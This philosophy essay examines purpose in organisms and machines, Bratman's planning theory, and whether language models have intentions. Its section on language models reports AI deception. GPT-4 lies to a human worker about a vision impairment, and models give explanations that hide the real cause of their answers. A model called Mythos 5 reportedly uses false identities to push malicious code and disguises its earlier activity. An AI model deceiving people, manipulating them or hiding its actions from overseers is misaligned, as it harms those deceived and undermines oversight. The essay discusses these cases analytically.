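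In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) find further arguments in Jonas's work. One is that science excluded purposes as a rule of method, which doesn't show that there are none. If so, a biologist can follow Monod's postulate without denying that organisms have purposes. Jonas also thought, much as Malcolm did about mechanism, that people who deny the reality of purpose contradict themselves in doing so. And he argued that evolution makes it implausible that humans alone have purposes. This last argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far back purposes began, since humans also descend from creatures without language. Metabolism is supposed to settle this by identifying which beings act for purposes.

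### Kant's natural purposes

Jonas's idea of a thing that keeps producing itself has a precursor in Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant distinguished such self-production from external purposiveness, the usefulness of one thing to another. Pine trees grow well in sandy soil that the sea has left behind, but Kant held that we could say the sea withdrew for their sake only if the pines were themselves purposes of nature. The chain of usefulness, like the chain of Jonas's questions about the pilot, has to end in something that is not merely useful.

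Kant called a thing a natural purpose if it is "cause and effect of itself", and his example was a tree. A tree produces another tree of the same kind, and it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own material. The tree and its leaves also depend on each other, and repeatedly stripping off the leaves will kill the tree.

He set two conditions. The parts must exist and have their form only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets only the first. One of its wheels can move another but does not produce it, and a watch that loses a wheel does not grow a new one.

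Kant thought that we can't explain such organisation by the powers of matter alone, so we have to study organisms as if they were purposive. He did not conclude that trees really have purposes. Nahas cites some scholars who say that Kant never entirely separated the idea of purpose from that of a mind that sets ends. Later theorists kept his description of parts that produce one another but tried to do without the "as if".

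### Autopoiesis and adaptivity

In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. Their definition has two parts:

1. The system's components interact so as to regenerate the network of processes that produced them.
2. These processes also make the system a distinct unit, separate from its surroundings.

A bacterium satisfies both. Its enzymes make the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can keep working. If the membrane bursts, the cell's contents drift apart and production stops. A car factory, by contrast, makes something other than itself.

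Maturana and Varela called the notion of purpose dispensable. They considered organisms to be machines of a special kind, and thought that talk of their purposes belonged only to an observer's description. In their view, if we can say how each component helps to produce the others, mentioning a goal adds nothing to the explanation. Nahas concludes from this that finding what is distinctive about living organisation does not by itself show that purposes are real.

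Varela later changed his mind about purpose. In a paper with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, he accepted Jonas's argument from our own experience of purpose. He kept the same definition of autopoiesis, so the definition was probably not what settled the question for him.

Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) pointed out that the definition of autopoiesis doesn't explain what it means for things to go better or worse for a cell. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a cell either keeps up its organisation or doesn't. A slowly starving cell is therefore as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies.

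Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is taking it towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it can counteract dangerous changes before it reaches that limit. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. Two cells with 40 units are equally alive, even if one is losing energy and the other is gaining it. If both carry on in the same way, they are not adaptive in this respect, but if the cell that is losing energy starts to move about more or burn less, it is responding to the threat before it dies.

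*E. coli* probably meets Di Paolo's condition, because it has a receptor that responds to changes in its own energy supply and affects its swimming. Its swimming towards sugar is weaker evidence. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can't use, and that mutants unable to digest a certain sugar still swim towards it. The receptors involved respond to a sign of food outside the cell, not to how the cell is doing.

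### What a part contributes

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines a part's function as its contribution to maintaining the system that maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart supplied and repaired. The heart's thumping sound contributes nothing to this, so making it is not a function. On this account, function doesn't depend on ancestry, so Swampman's heart would have a function as soon as his body depended on it.

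Later versions explain this mutual dependence in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes. For example, the cylinder of an engine constrains burning gas. It makes the gas push the piston instead of expanding in every direction, and it is much the same after each stroke. Constraints make useful work possible, but building and repairing them also takes work. An organism does this work itself, using energy from its surroundings.

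A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. In the bacterium, the membrane depends on the enzymes that make its molecules, and the enzymes depend on the membrane to hold them together. The parts of an engine all need one another to move the car, but none builds or repairs another, so the engine is not closed in this sense.

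Reproduction is a problem for the account. Ovaries do little to keep a particular animal alive, and pregnancy can endanger it, yet reproductive organs plainly have functions. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, replied that parents and offspring can belong to one organisation that maintains itself across generations. Critics object that this brings back the history the account was meant to avoid. The reply also changes whose good the function serves. If the self-maintaining system is a lineage, what is good for it may be bad for the animal, and it is odd to say that a lineage has a stake in anything.

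### The candle flame

A candle flame also helps keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, which burns and produces more heat. The hot gases rise and draw in fresh air. If self-maintenance of this kind were enough to give something a good of its own, blowing out a candle would be bad for the flame.

Mossio and colleagues avoid this result by requiring a system to be differentiated, with distinct parts that make different contributions. A flame seems to be a single process, but Michael Faraday pointed out in his lectures on the candle that the rising air cools the outer edge of the wax and keeps it solid, forming a cup that holds the melted wax for the wick. The cup depends on the current of air, which depends on the flame, which depends on the wax in the cup. Critics of the organisational account argue that a flame can achieve closure if we analyse it closely enough,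 and that the choice of which constraints to count is partly ours. This is a serious objection to a theory meant to identify functions non-arbitrarily.

Requiring adaptivity excludes the flame more convincingly. The flame shrinks when little wax reaches the wick, but it isn't rationing its fuel. Its size follows directly from the fuel it receives, much as the force on Nagel's marble follows from how far someone has pushed it up the bowl. In *E. coli*, separate proteins connect the receptors to the motors that drive its swimming, and a mutation can break that connection and leave the cell alive but unable to steer. The flame has no comparable part that could fail while the rest of it burned normally.

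The thermostat has a connection that can fail, but it maintains a room's temperature rather than itself. Dennett's imagined robot, which protects a sleeper for centuries, combines these features differently.

| System | Does it produce its own parts? | Does it counteract threats to itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Candle flame | In a limited way | No |
| Dennett's robot | No | Yes |
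| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes |

### A norm or a condition of survival

Organisational theorists argue that a heart ought to pump because the organism, and the heart with it, would otherwise cease to exist. Luca Corti (2023), whose criticism Nahas discusses, agrees that they would cease to exist but does not accept that the heart therefore ought to pump. The fact that a system needs something in order to exist doesn't show that it ought to get it. A puddle will dry up unless rain replaces the water that evaporates, but it doesn't follow that anything has gone wrong in a drought. The argument about the heart needs a further premise, that it is good for the organism to go on existing, and Corti thinks this premise doesn't follow from the idea of closure.

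A defender of organisational norms can make a weaker claim, as selected-effect theorists do when they speak of what a heart is "supposed to" do. An organisational norm may just be a standard for sorting what an organism does into successes and failures. Survival is a sensible standard for a bacterium because, unlike the puddle, it works against its own breakdown.

I think this weaker claim survives Corti's objection.

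It is also much less than Jonas wanted. A drought harms a tree by this standard, although few people believe that the tree minds. Self-maintenance bears directly only on whether an outcome can be good or bad for a system, which is a different question from whether the system cares about it.

### Dying for a cause

Nahas points out that if an organism's goals are whatever effects explain its continued existence, it can have only one goal, which is to continue existing. But people smoke, and they whistle even though it doesn't help them survive. Salmon exhaust themselves swimming upriver to spawn, and then die. The hardest case for the theory is someone who knowingly gives up her life, such as a captured courier who lets her captors shoot her rather than name the other members of her resistance group.

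One answer is that the courier's death helps to maintain a larger system, the group. Similarly, cells between the fingers of a human embryo die, which lets the fingers separate. But unlike those cells, which serve the embryo's development, the courier has a purpose of her own. If the purpose belongs only to the group, the theory leaves out the purpose she had in refusing to talk.

Di Paolo and two colleagues suggested in 2017 that habits also maintain themselves, since each performance makes the next one easier, and that this can give actions goals of their own. Nahas objects that someone who waves to a waiter wants the waiter's attention, not the ability to wave again. The goal would also belong to the habit rather than the person, as if every action were like those in alien hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand acts against the patient's will. The proposal also can't explain the courier's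 case, since dying can't be a habit that the courier maintains.

A better answer separates what makes a being capable of having goals from what its goals are. Perhaps only something that has to maintain itself can have a stake in anything, but once it can, it may come to value other things more than its own survival, which fits the case of the courier. However, defenders of the theory can then no longer infer a being's goals from its organisation, and they still have to explain why only self-maintaining things can have goals.

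### Building something with a stake

The definition of autopoiesis allows artificial examples, because Maturana and Varela didn't restrict what a system could be made of. Dennett's robot doesn't qualify as described, because its steel frame would last for years after its energy ran out. But if the robot had to keep rebuilding its frame, circuits and repair tools from materials it collected, and would fall apart if it stopped, it would meet the organisational conditions, even though engineers had built the first version.

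Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives a reason to doubt that a mechanism can have a project. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change and rest within themselves, while artefacts, considered as artefacts, do not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie classes advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment.

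Such a system may still tend to preserve itself if it has to pursue an imposed end over a long period, because it must keep running to do so. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that a given end requires certain means. A bacterium differs, on Jonas's view, because it gets sugar in order to go on existing. An AI system's resistance to being switched off therefore does not by itself show that the system has a stake in its own existence.

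Fourie's classification is plausible for systems that people build, power and repair. It is harder to apply to the robot that rebuilds itself, because the source of its upkeep would be inside it. Either such a robot would count as natural in Aristotle's sense, or a thing with a maker could still have ends of its own.

### The missing agent

Nahas argues that cybernetics and much of twentieth-century biology mistakenly modelled organisms on artefacts. An artefact has a purpose only because an agent makes or uses it, so modelling organisms this way presupposes the purpose it was supposed to explain. Mayr, for example, said that a genetic program directs an organism towards its goals. Nahas replies that a program has a purpose because someone wrote it. If natural selection wrote the genetic program, the purpose still comes from outside the organism.

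This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the comparison with artefacts explains whose goal a system pursues, but it is less effective against a more limited use of the comparison. Rosenblueth and colleagues could compare how a torpedo and a cat steer without considering what the navy wanted, and Nahas himself accepts that artefacts can be useful models of organisms.

He then compares two accounts of what an agent is. The autonomy account is the organisational theory based on closure. It is an attempt to show, starting from physics, how a system with a goal could arise. On this account, explanation by goals is a special kind of causal explanation, in which an organism's activities help to cause its continued existence.

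Denis Walsh and Fermin Fulda's ecological account starts from behaviour. An agent has a repertoire of things it can do, and it draws on them according to what its surroundings offer, to reach a goal. Walsh and Fulda don't derive these notions from physics. Fulda compares them to the viscosity of a fluid, which scientists describe without mentioning the molecules that produce it.

On the ecological account, a goal explains an action without being one of its causes. Nahas illustrates this with William James's comparison between Romeo and iron filings. Filings blocked from a magnet by a card stay pressed against the card, but Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, looks for a way over or round it. If he had loved someone in another part of Verona, he would have taken a different route, so his route depends systematically on his goal. The goal also explains why climbing the wall was appropriate,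 which a list of his muscle movements would not.

The autonomy account explains how agents are physically possible, but it has trouble explaining any goal except survival. The ecological account applies to the courier's goal as easily as to Romeo's, but it assumes the notion of a goal that the autonomy account is meant to explain. It is also less clear which systems the ecological account covers. A torpedo has a small repertoire and responds to its surroundings, so the account may cover it too.

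Nahas suggests a way to distinguish agents from other systems by comparing a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with a mouse going there for cheese. The ball could not have had any other "goal", but a frightened mouse may forget the cheese and jump out. By this test, a simple torpedo is not an agent because it can't give up the chase to pursue another goal. But the test concerns how flexibly a system changes its goals, so a robot with several competing aims might pass it without maintaining itself.

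Nahas prefers the ecological account and adds the idea of a way of life. A squirrel buries acorns, licks its wounds and fights off rivals, and over time these activities fit together into the life of a squirrel. Its end is to live that way, not merely to exist. This makes better sense of the salmon, since swimming upriver to spawn is part of how salmon live even though it kills them. Unlike the squirrel, which doesn't decide to live as a squirrel, the courier chose to join the resistance when she could have stayed at home.

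## From having a goal to having an intention or a project

A courier who joins a resistance movement has to learn a code, invent reasons for her train journeys and stop seeing friends who talk too much. A squirrel that buries acorns for the winter does not have to make such arrangements. Both pursue goals, so calling their behaviour goal-directed does not capture the difference.

### Asking why

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* quotes her explanation that this is the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. A man writing to his bank can give his reason for writing. If he knocks a cup off the table because a noise startled him, he can say what caused it, but he had no reason for doing it.

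He can also reject the question by saying that he didn't know he was doing that. Someone may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. He is then intentionally sawing a plank, but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. The reply "For no particular reason," by contrast, accepts the question. A woman who walks home through the park for no particular reason still does so intentionally.

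In Anscombe's main example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is filling the water supply of a house, and asked again, he says he is poisoning the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action, and each answer gives an intention with which he does what the earlier descriptions mention. The pump also creaks, but he doesn't mention that in his answers. An observer of a torpedo has trouble saying which of its many effects is its goal, whereas the man's answers pick out only some of the effects of his action.

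Suppose the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this is not the required kind of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats him as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he doesn't intend to. On both views, someone can expect a result without aiming at it.

Anscombe thought that animals without language can have intentions. For example, we explain why a cat is crouching and slinking along by saying that it is stalking a bird. She also asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so, and her example of the man at the pump shows why that is doubtful.

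Another of her examples concerns a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A thermostat contains something like the man's list. When it is set to twenty degrees and the room is at eighteen, it heats the room and leaves the setting alone. So a mechanism can have a state that the world is supposed to match, but this gives it only a goal, not an intention or a project.

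### Plans that stay settled

People also intend things they have not begun to do. Donald Davidson at first explained intention entirely by the reasons behind actions, but later saw that this left out someone who intends to review a book and has not yet opened it. Most philosophers since have treated intending as a mental state. Michael Thompson, who follows Anscombe, holds that intending is a way of already being engaged in an action, however little of it has happened. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for an intention inside a mechanism. But a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route may take a wrong turn, after which he can no longer do what he intends. It is hard to explain how his steps are still directed at that outcome except by an intention inside him.

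In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman argued that the state of intending is more than a strong desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. "We are planning creatures," he wrote. He imagined an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. He hits the left one intentionally, since he was trying to, but he tried equally hard to hit the right one. If trying meant intending, he would have intended two things that he knew he couldn't do together, which is irrational, and there was nothing irrational about how he played.

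Bratman concluded that the man aimed at each target without intending to hit it. Some philosophers reply that his intentions were conditional, for example, to hit the left target unless he hit the right one first. Even so, the example illustrates a difference between goals and intentions. People often want things that exclude each other, but there is something wrong with settling on both.

Bratman (1987) developed this into a theory on which intentions are elements of partial plans. For example, suppose the writer decided to write her book instead of taking a well-paid job at a museum. The book would have six chapters and take three years.

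From then on she no longer compared the book with the museum. This resistance to reconsideration matters. If she had reopened the question every morning, with a 99 per cent chance each time of deciding to carry on, her chance of carrying on through all 300 mornings would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

Deciding to write a book, unlike merely wishing to write one, also meant that she had to work out how to do it. She formed narrower intentions, to write from six until nine each day and to spend May in an archive in Lisbon. Her plan was partial, since she could leave choosing a flight until April.

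Then an editor offered her a translation job that would have taken up every morning until summer. She turned it down without asking whether it was more attractive than the book. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this as filtering options through a commitment already made. An invitation to lecture one Saturday didn't conflict with the book, so she considered whether she would enjoy it.

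In the second year of work on her book, a writer found that the argument of her third chapter failed. She still intended to write the book, but she gave up her original plan for the chapter. The new version no longer supported the fifth chapter, so she changed that too and asked the publisher for four more months. If she had found that the documents in Lisbon were forgeries, she might have had to give up the whole book. A torpedo also changes course when its target moves, but it has no intermediate aims to give up while it keeps the final one.

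The writer expects the book to annoy her old supervisor, but she takes no steps to make sure it does. If he likes it, nothing in her plan has failed. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which summarises the roles Bratman gave to intentions, notes that agents track whether they are succeeding but need not intend every side effect they expect.

### A machine that makes plans

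Each of these features concerns what a state does, such as what it rules out, what further thinking it starts and what makes it go away. A functionalist can therefore argue that an intention is whatever state plays this role, and that a mechanism could have one. Computer scientists have built systems on this pattern. In 1988 Bratman himself published a design for a planning agent with two researchers in artificial intelligence, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) credits the main formulation of such belief-desire-intention systems to Rao and Georgeff in the 1990s. A typical system repeats a cycle:

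1. It updates its beliefs from what its sensors report.
2. It lists options that would serve its desires or fill gaps in its current plans.
3. It discards options that conflict with its intentions.
4. It adopts one of the remaining options as a new intention.
5. It carries out the next step of a plan and checks whether to drop anything.

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) uses the same notions to describe a student's plan to take a degree. She must enrol before sitting exams and can register for each exam only during a set period. If she fails one, the plan gains new tasks but the goal stays the same, much as the writer's failed chapter led to a new one.

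How often such a system should reconsider its plans is partly a practical question. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested simulated agents that scored points by reaching holes in a grid before the holes disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious ones reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they spent less time deliberating, and the cautious ones did better when it changed fast.

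Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried in 1990 to define commitment exactly. As *Proactive AI* (2026) notes, their account includes conditions under which a change of belief permits an agent to drop a goal. In its simplest form, an agent is committed to making something true if:

1. it believes that the thing is not true yet,
2. it wants it to be true later, and
3. it will go on wanting this until it believes either that the thing is true or that it never will be.

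Their paper opens with a joke about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but never brings one because it has decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and it then brings a beer even after its owner has said never mind. After further repairs, the owner asks for the last bottle in the house, and Willie fetches it, smashes it and rolls away. Willie was supposed to keep a commitment until it had fulfilled it or found it impossible, and smashing the last bottle made this one impossible to fulfil.

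A robot that wanted its owner to have the beer would not need a rule against smashing bottles, though engineers can add one. The three conditions allow a robot to treat getting rid of a commitment as just as good as fulfilling it.

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) reconstructs a more general argument that Lynne Rudder Baker gave in 1981. She held that to intend something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. This takes a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information about oneself can supply. Oedipus, for example, demanded that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer. Baker concluded that machines can't form intentions, and therefore can't act, because they only process information by rules.

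Berkich answers with an account he takes from Davidson. On this account, someone acts with an intention if a favourable attitude and a belief about means cause the action in the right way. The condition "in the right way" excludes accidents. If Smith boards a plane for London, Ontario, thinking it is going to England, and a hijacker diverts it to England, Smith gets what he intended only by luck. The account doesn't require anyone to think "I". Berkich adds that a caveman fleeing a tiger might not escape if he had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it.

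Baker was right that information about oneself has to connect with one's own behavior. If a robot called unit 7 receives the message "unit 7 has a flat battery", it must treat the message as about itself before it will recharge. But engineers can arrange that without giving the robot self-consciousness. Baker later accepted that a dog digging up a bone it has buried reasons from its own point of view without having a concept of itself.

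### What a project adds

Suppose a publisher hires a ghostwriter to produce a similar book. She follows the same plan, gets up at the same hour and rewrites the same chapter. She intends to write the book just as firmly as the writer does. But if the publisher cancels the contract and pays her in full, she is delighted to have her mornings back, whereas cancelling the book would be a calamity for the writer. Both women have intentions, but only the writer has a project, because only she cares about the book for its own sake.

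In the 1970s, the moral philosopher Bernard Williams described an especially strong kind of caring. Most desires depend on the assumption that the person will go on living. Someone who wants lunch, for example, assumes he will be alive to eat it. Williams called a desire categorical if it doesn't depend on that assumption and can itself give the person a reason to stay alive. A ground project is a project, or a set of them, that gives someone such a reason. It can be as ordinary as bringing up a child or finishing a book, and most people have several, so losing one doesn't usually leave them without a reason to live.

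Organisational theories begin with a system that maintains itself and try to derive its goals, whereas Williams began with what a person cares about and derived a reason to survive. His order suits the courier, because Williams thought that someone could have good reason to die for a ground project. It does not show that survival matters only to people who have such projects. A newborn baby has none, and people who have lost all of theirs often go on living and are afraid to die. Nor is every project a ground project, since a man can care about restoring a boat without it being part of his reason for living.

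Martin Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre used the idea of projecting oneself to explain why things have significance at all. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger wrote that a hammer is for fastening boards, that the boards are for keeping out the weather, and that keeping out the weather is for the sake of someone's living in a certain way. He held that people understand themselves through possibilities, such as being a carpenter or a parent, and that a hammer has significance in light of those possibilities. He denied that this kind of projection means following a thought-out plan. A plan to fix the roof on Tuesday, for example, makes sense only to someone to whom houses and bad weather already matter.

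In Sartre's example, a crag is an obstacle to someone who wants to move it and a help to someone who wants to climb it for the view, but in itself it is neither. Coscioni and colleagues describe two women running in the woods when it begins to rain. One finds the rain a nuisance and goes home. The other takes it as a challenge, perhaps because her mother always encouraged her to test her limits, and keeps running.

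Bratman's theory describes what happens after the writer has decided to write the book, while Heidegger's and Sartre's accounts concern why a free August looked to her like time for writing. Heidegger and Sartre seem right that people rarely begin with neutral facts and then decide what to care about. It is harder to show that a mechanism could not find things significant in this way. The runner's history has changed what she notices and how she responds, but these changes are causes and effects, and a functionalist will say that a machine could undergo them too.

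### Whether caring is a role

John Haugeland summed up the opposite view in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". His subject was what it takes to understand ordinary language. Suppose a teacher retires after thirty years, and her colleagues give her a card with her name misspelt. She thanks them and leaves early. A program could store the rule that misspelt cards offend people, but Haugeland thought that we follow such stories because we have self-respect of our own to lose.

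Understanding a story doesn't require sharing its characters' concerns, since an atheist can understand why a priest is horrified by sacrilege. But it may require having some concerns, and the programs of 1979 had none.

Whether a machine could have a project depends on what caring is. Harry Frankfurt argued that people who care about something can be harmed when it goes badly, and that they want to go on wanting it. An addict, by contrast, may crave a drug and wish he didn't. If a pill could remove all desire to write, a ghostwriter whose contract had been cancelled might take it gladly, but a writer who cares about her book would refuse because she doesn't want to become indifferent to it.

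Refusing the pill is not quite enough. A chess computer that could foresee a change to its program that would stop it from trying to win might resist the change simply because it would then win fewer games. It would be protecting its goal as a means to achieving that goal, without caring about winning in any further sense.

We learn more from what happens when a project is lost. If the writer's only manuscript burned, she might be unable to work for weeks, find that her other plans had lost their point and think differently about the past two years. A system built on Cohen and Levesque's conditions would mark the goal as impossible and turn to the next one. But this too is a difference in what the two systems do. An engineer could build a system whose other aims depended on the lost goal and which took a long time to reorganise them.

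Someone who still denied that such a machine cared would have to say what was missing. It might be a body that can perish, as Jonas thought, or the felt quality of grief, which would make caring a matter of consciousness. Haugeland didn't specify which in his slogan. In later essays he described commitment partly by what it leads people to do. Scientists, for example, reject results that their theory excludes, but eventually give up the theory if such results keep coming. Described this way, commitment sounds more like a role than the slogan suggests. So Haugeland was right about the computers he knew, which lacked even the outward pattern of caring, but his remark gives no reason to think every mechanism must lack it.

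### Intentions in language models

The current dispute began as one about the meaning of words. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's output can have a literal meaning only if the model has suitable intentions, and that it has none. In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita has said something false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat her sentence is about.

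On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita's intention can be implicit. She doesn't have to think about conventions or meanings, but her concept of the animal, not her concept of the sports equipment, must explain why she used the word "bat". They give several reasons why language models lack even implicit intentions. Training rewards a model for predicting text, the choice of each token is partly random, and "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment.

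The last reason is weaker than it looks, because "bat" has the same vector only when it enters the network. Each layer then changes that vector in response to the surrounding words, so "bat" after "cave" and "bat" after "cricket" produce different internal states. These states could distinguish the two meanings, but they aren't necessarily intentions.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had already argued against the other premise in 2024. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model gets its words from texts with a similar history, so its words may refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case of Saul Kripke's. If someone hears the name "Napoleon"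 and gives it to a pet aardvark, their use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor, so Kripke thought the hearer must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they heard it from.

But the aardvark example shows only that a new intention can break the link, not that a further intention is needed to preserve it. Words might keep their usual reference unless somebody changes it. If so, a model with no intentions would leave the link intact. Mandelkern and Linzen also suggest that any intention required would be so slight that nobody has clearly shown that models lack it.

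Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copies are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about photocopies because the machine preserves what an author meant. They then imagine a community that writes the same texts as English speakers but means different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same connections and give the same answers, so it can't be responding to meaning. The difference wouldn't affect a photocopier's output either, and it matters more for a model only because a model produces sentences nobody has written before.

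According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, chatbot text appears meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that social conventions give the sentences their ordinary meaning, without any pretence. They discuss a conversation, published by the writer Amanda Guinzburg in 2025, in which ChatGPT claimed to be reading "every word" of her essays and then attributed to her lines that she had never written. It is natural to call these claims false, and a meaningless string can't be false. Stone and Stojnić defend the meaning of such sentences without supposing that chatbots have minds or intentions, and they set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by them.

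That separation is sensible, and it means that neither side's view of what a model's words mean settles whether the model intends anything. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), applies Millikan's theory to argue that a model's words may be meaningful because of their history. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this would not show that the model uses them intentionally. What systems do over a series of steps is better evidence of intention.

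*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in writing, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The written reasoning looks like an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", given before the act. But a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and explained the choice without mentioning the pattern. This doesn't show that models have no reasons, since people also misreport theirs, but it means that we can't assume a model's answer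 to "Why?" is accurate.

A more recent case involved more planning. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about a cyber-security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several false identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These steps fit Bratman's description of finding means to an end and revising them after a setback. The case is only one anecdote, as Fourie acknowledges, and we can't tell from it whether the model would have dropped the end if the reason for it had disappeared.

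Fourie's typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. It does not specify how much intention a system has. He doubts that any AI system meets the requirements for individual moral agency, but he thinks the law might treat such a system as an agent without settling that question, as it already does with companies.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) makes the bolder claim that the success of Dennett's intentional stance is evidence of real agency, rather than what agency consists in. He thinks we should believe in a system's goals if we need them to explain what it does, just as we believe in gravity because it explains how things move. A goal controls an action if the action would not have happened without the goal and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. List allows that agency comes in degrees and attributes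 it to the whole system, much as we attribute choices to a person rather than to their brain.

List gives a good account of how a high-level explanation can be true of a machine that also has a complete low-level explanation. But he defines an intentional agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Such an agent could want two incompatible things, like the man at the video games, and never settle on either. So List's argument can support the claim that a system has goals of some complexity, but it does not show that the system has commitments in Bratman's sense.

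Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that picking a token at random is not choosing, and denies that language models own what they produce as commitments. The point about randomness is correct, but it doesn't settle whether a model can be committed to what it produces. A person who chooses between two holidays by tossing a coin can become committed to one through what she does afterwards, such as booking the flight. If an AI agent writes a plan in a file, works through it for hours and rejects steps that conflict with it, the plan serves some of the functions of an intention. One might object that the file serves these functions and the model does not. On List's view, the intention would belong to the model and the file together.

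The remaining doubt is whether a system can adopt a goal as its own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, hold that a fully autonomous agent must be able to set its own goals and to examine and revise the values behind them. They compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, except that the systems can't revise what training has given them. The comparison suggests that full autonomy is too strict a requirement for having a project. A man brought up to put his family's honour above everything may spend ten years rebuilding its reputation without ever questioning whether he should. He may lack autonomy, but rebuilding it is still his project, because he is committed to it and cares how it turns out.

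### Thermostat, torpedo, bacterium and writer

The weekly temperature schedule in a programmable thermostat belongs to the owner, although storing it looks like having a plan. If an entry is missing, the thermostat doesn't work out what would serve the rest of the schedule, and it has no other options that the schedule could rule out.

Some torpedoes lock on to one ship and ignore the others. This resembles a small part of having an intention, because an earlier selection excludes alternatives. But the torpedo would keep going if the war ended while it was in the water. It has no reason of its own for attacking the ship, so it can't detect that a reason for the attack no longer holds.

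*E. coli* has a stake in finding food that the torpedo lacks in finding ships. Monod discovered in the 1940s that bacteria with both glucose and lactose use up the glucose first and only then make the enzymes for digesting lactose. They seem to rank their options because glucose holds back those enzymes while it is present. If someone adds more glucose later, the cell switches back. Nothing in it settles on glucose and keeps to that choice when circumstances change.

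The writer meets all the conditions, and her case also shows a limit of the 1943 definition, on which a goal is a final condition that a system reaches. She would refuse a ghostwriter who offered to produce a better book by Easter, because she set out to write the book herself. If she wanted only the final condition, a finished book with her name on the cover, she would have no reason to refuse.

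## The argument that physical structure has no meaning of its own

A functionalist can say that a machine is committed to a plan if one of its states plays the right role. This assumes there is a fact about which roles its states play, or at least about which program it runs. Some philosophers deny this and hold that nothing is a computer, let alone a computer with plans, until someone interprets it as one.

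Their argument has several versions, but most of them follow roughly these steps:

1. The same physical structure fits many conflicting interpretations.
2. Nothing physical about the structure makes one of them correct and the others wrong.
3. A structure has a definite meaning only if something makes one interpretation correct.
4. So any definite meaning it has comes from outside it, from someone who interprets it.
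5. So no physical structure has a meaning of its own.

In the Chinese Room, Searle assumed that the room ran a program and asked whether it understood Chinese. If physical structure has no meaning of its own, we can also doubt that the room ran a program.

### One gate, two truth tables

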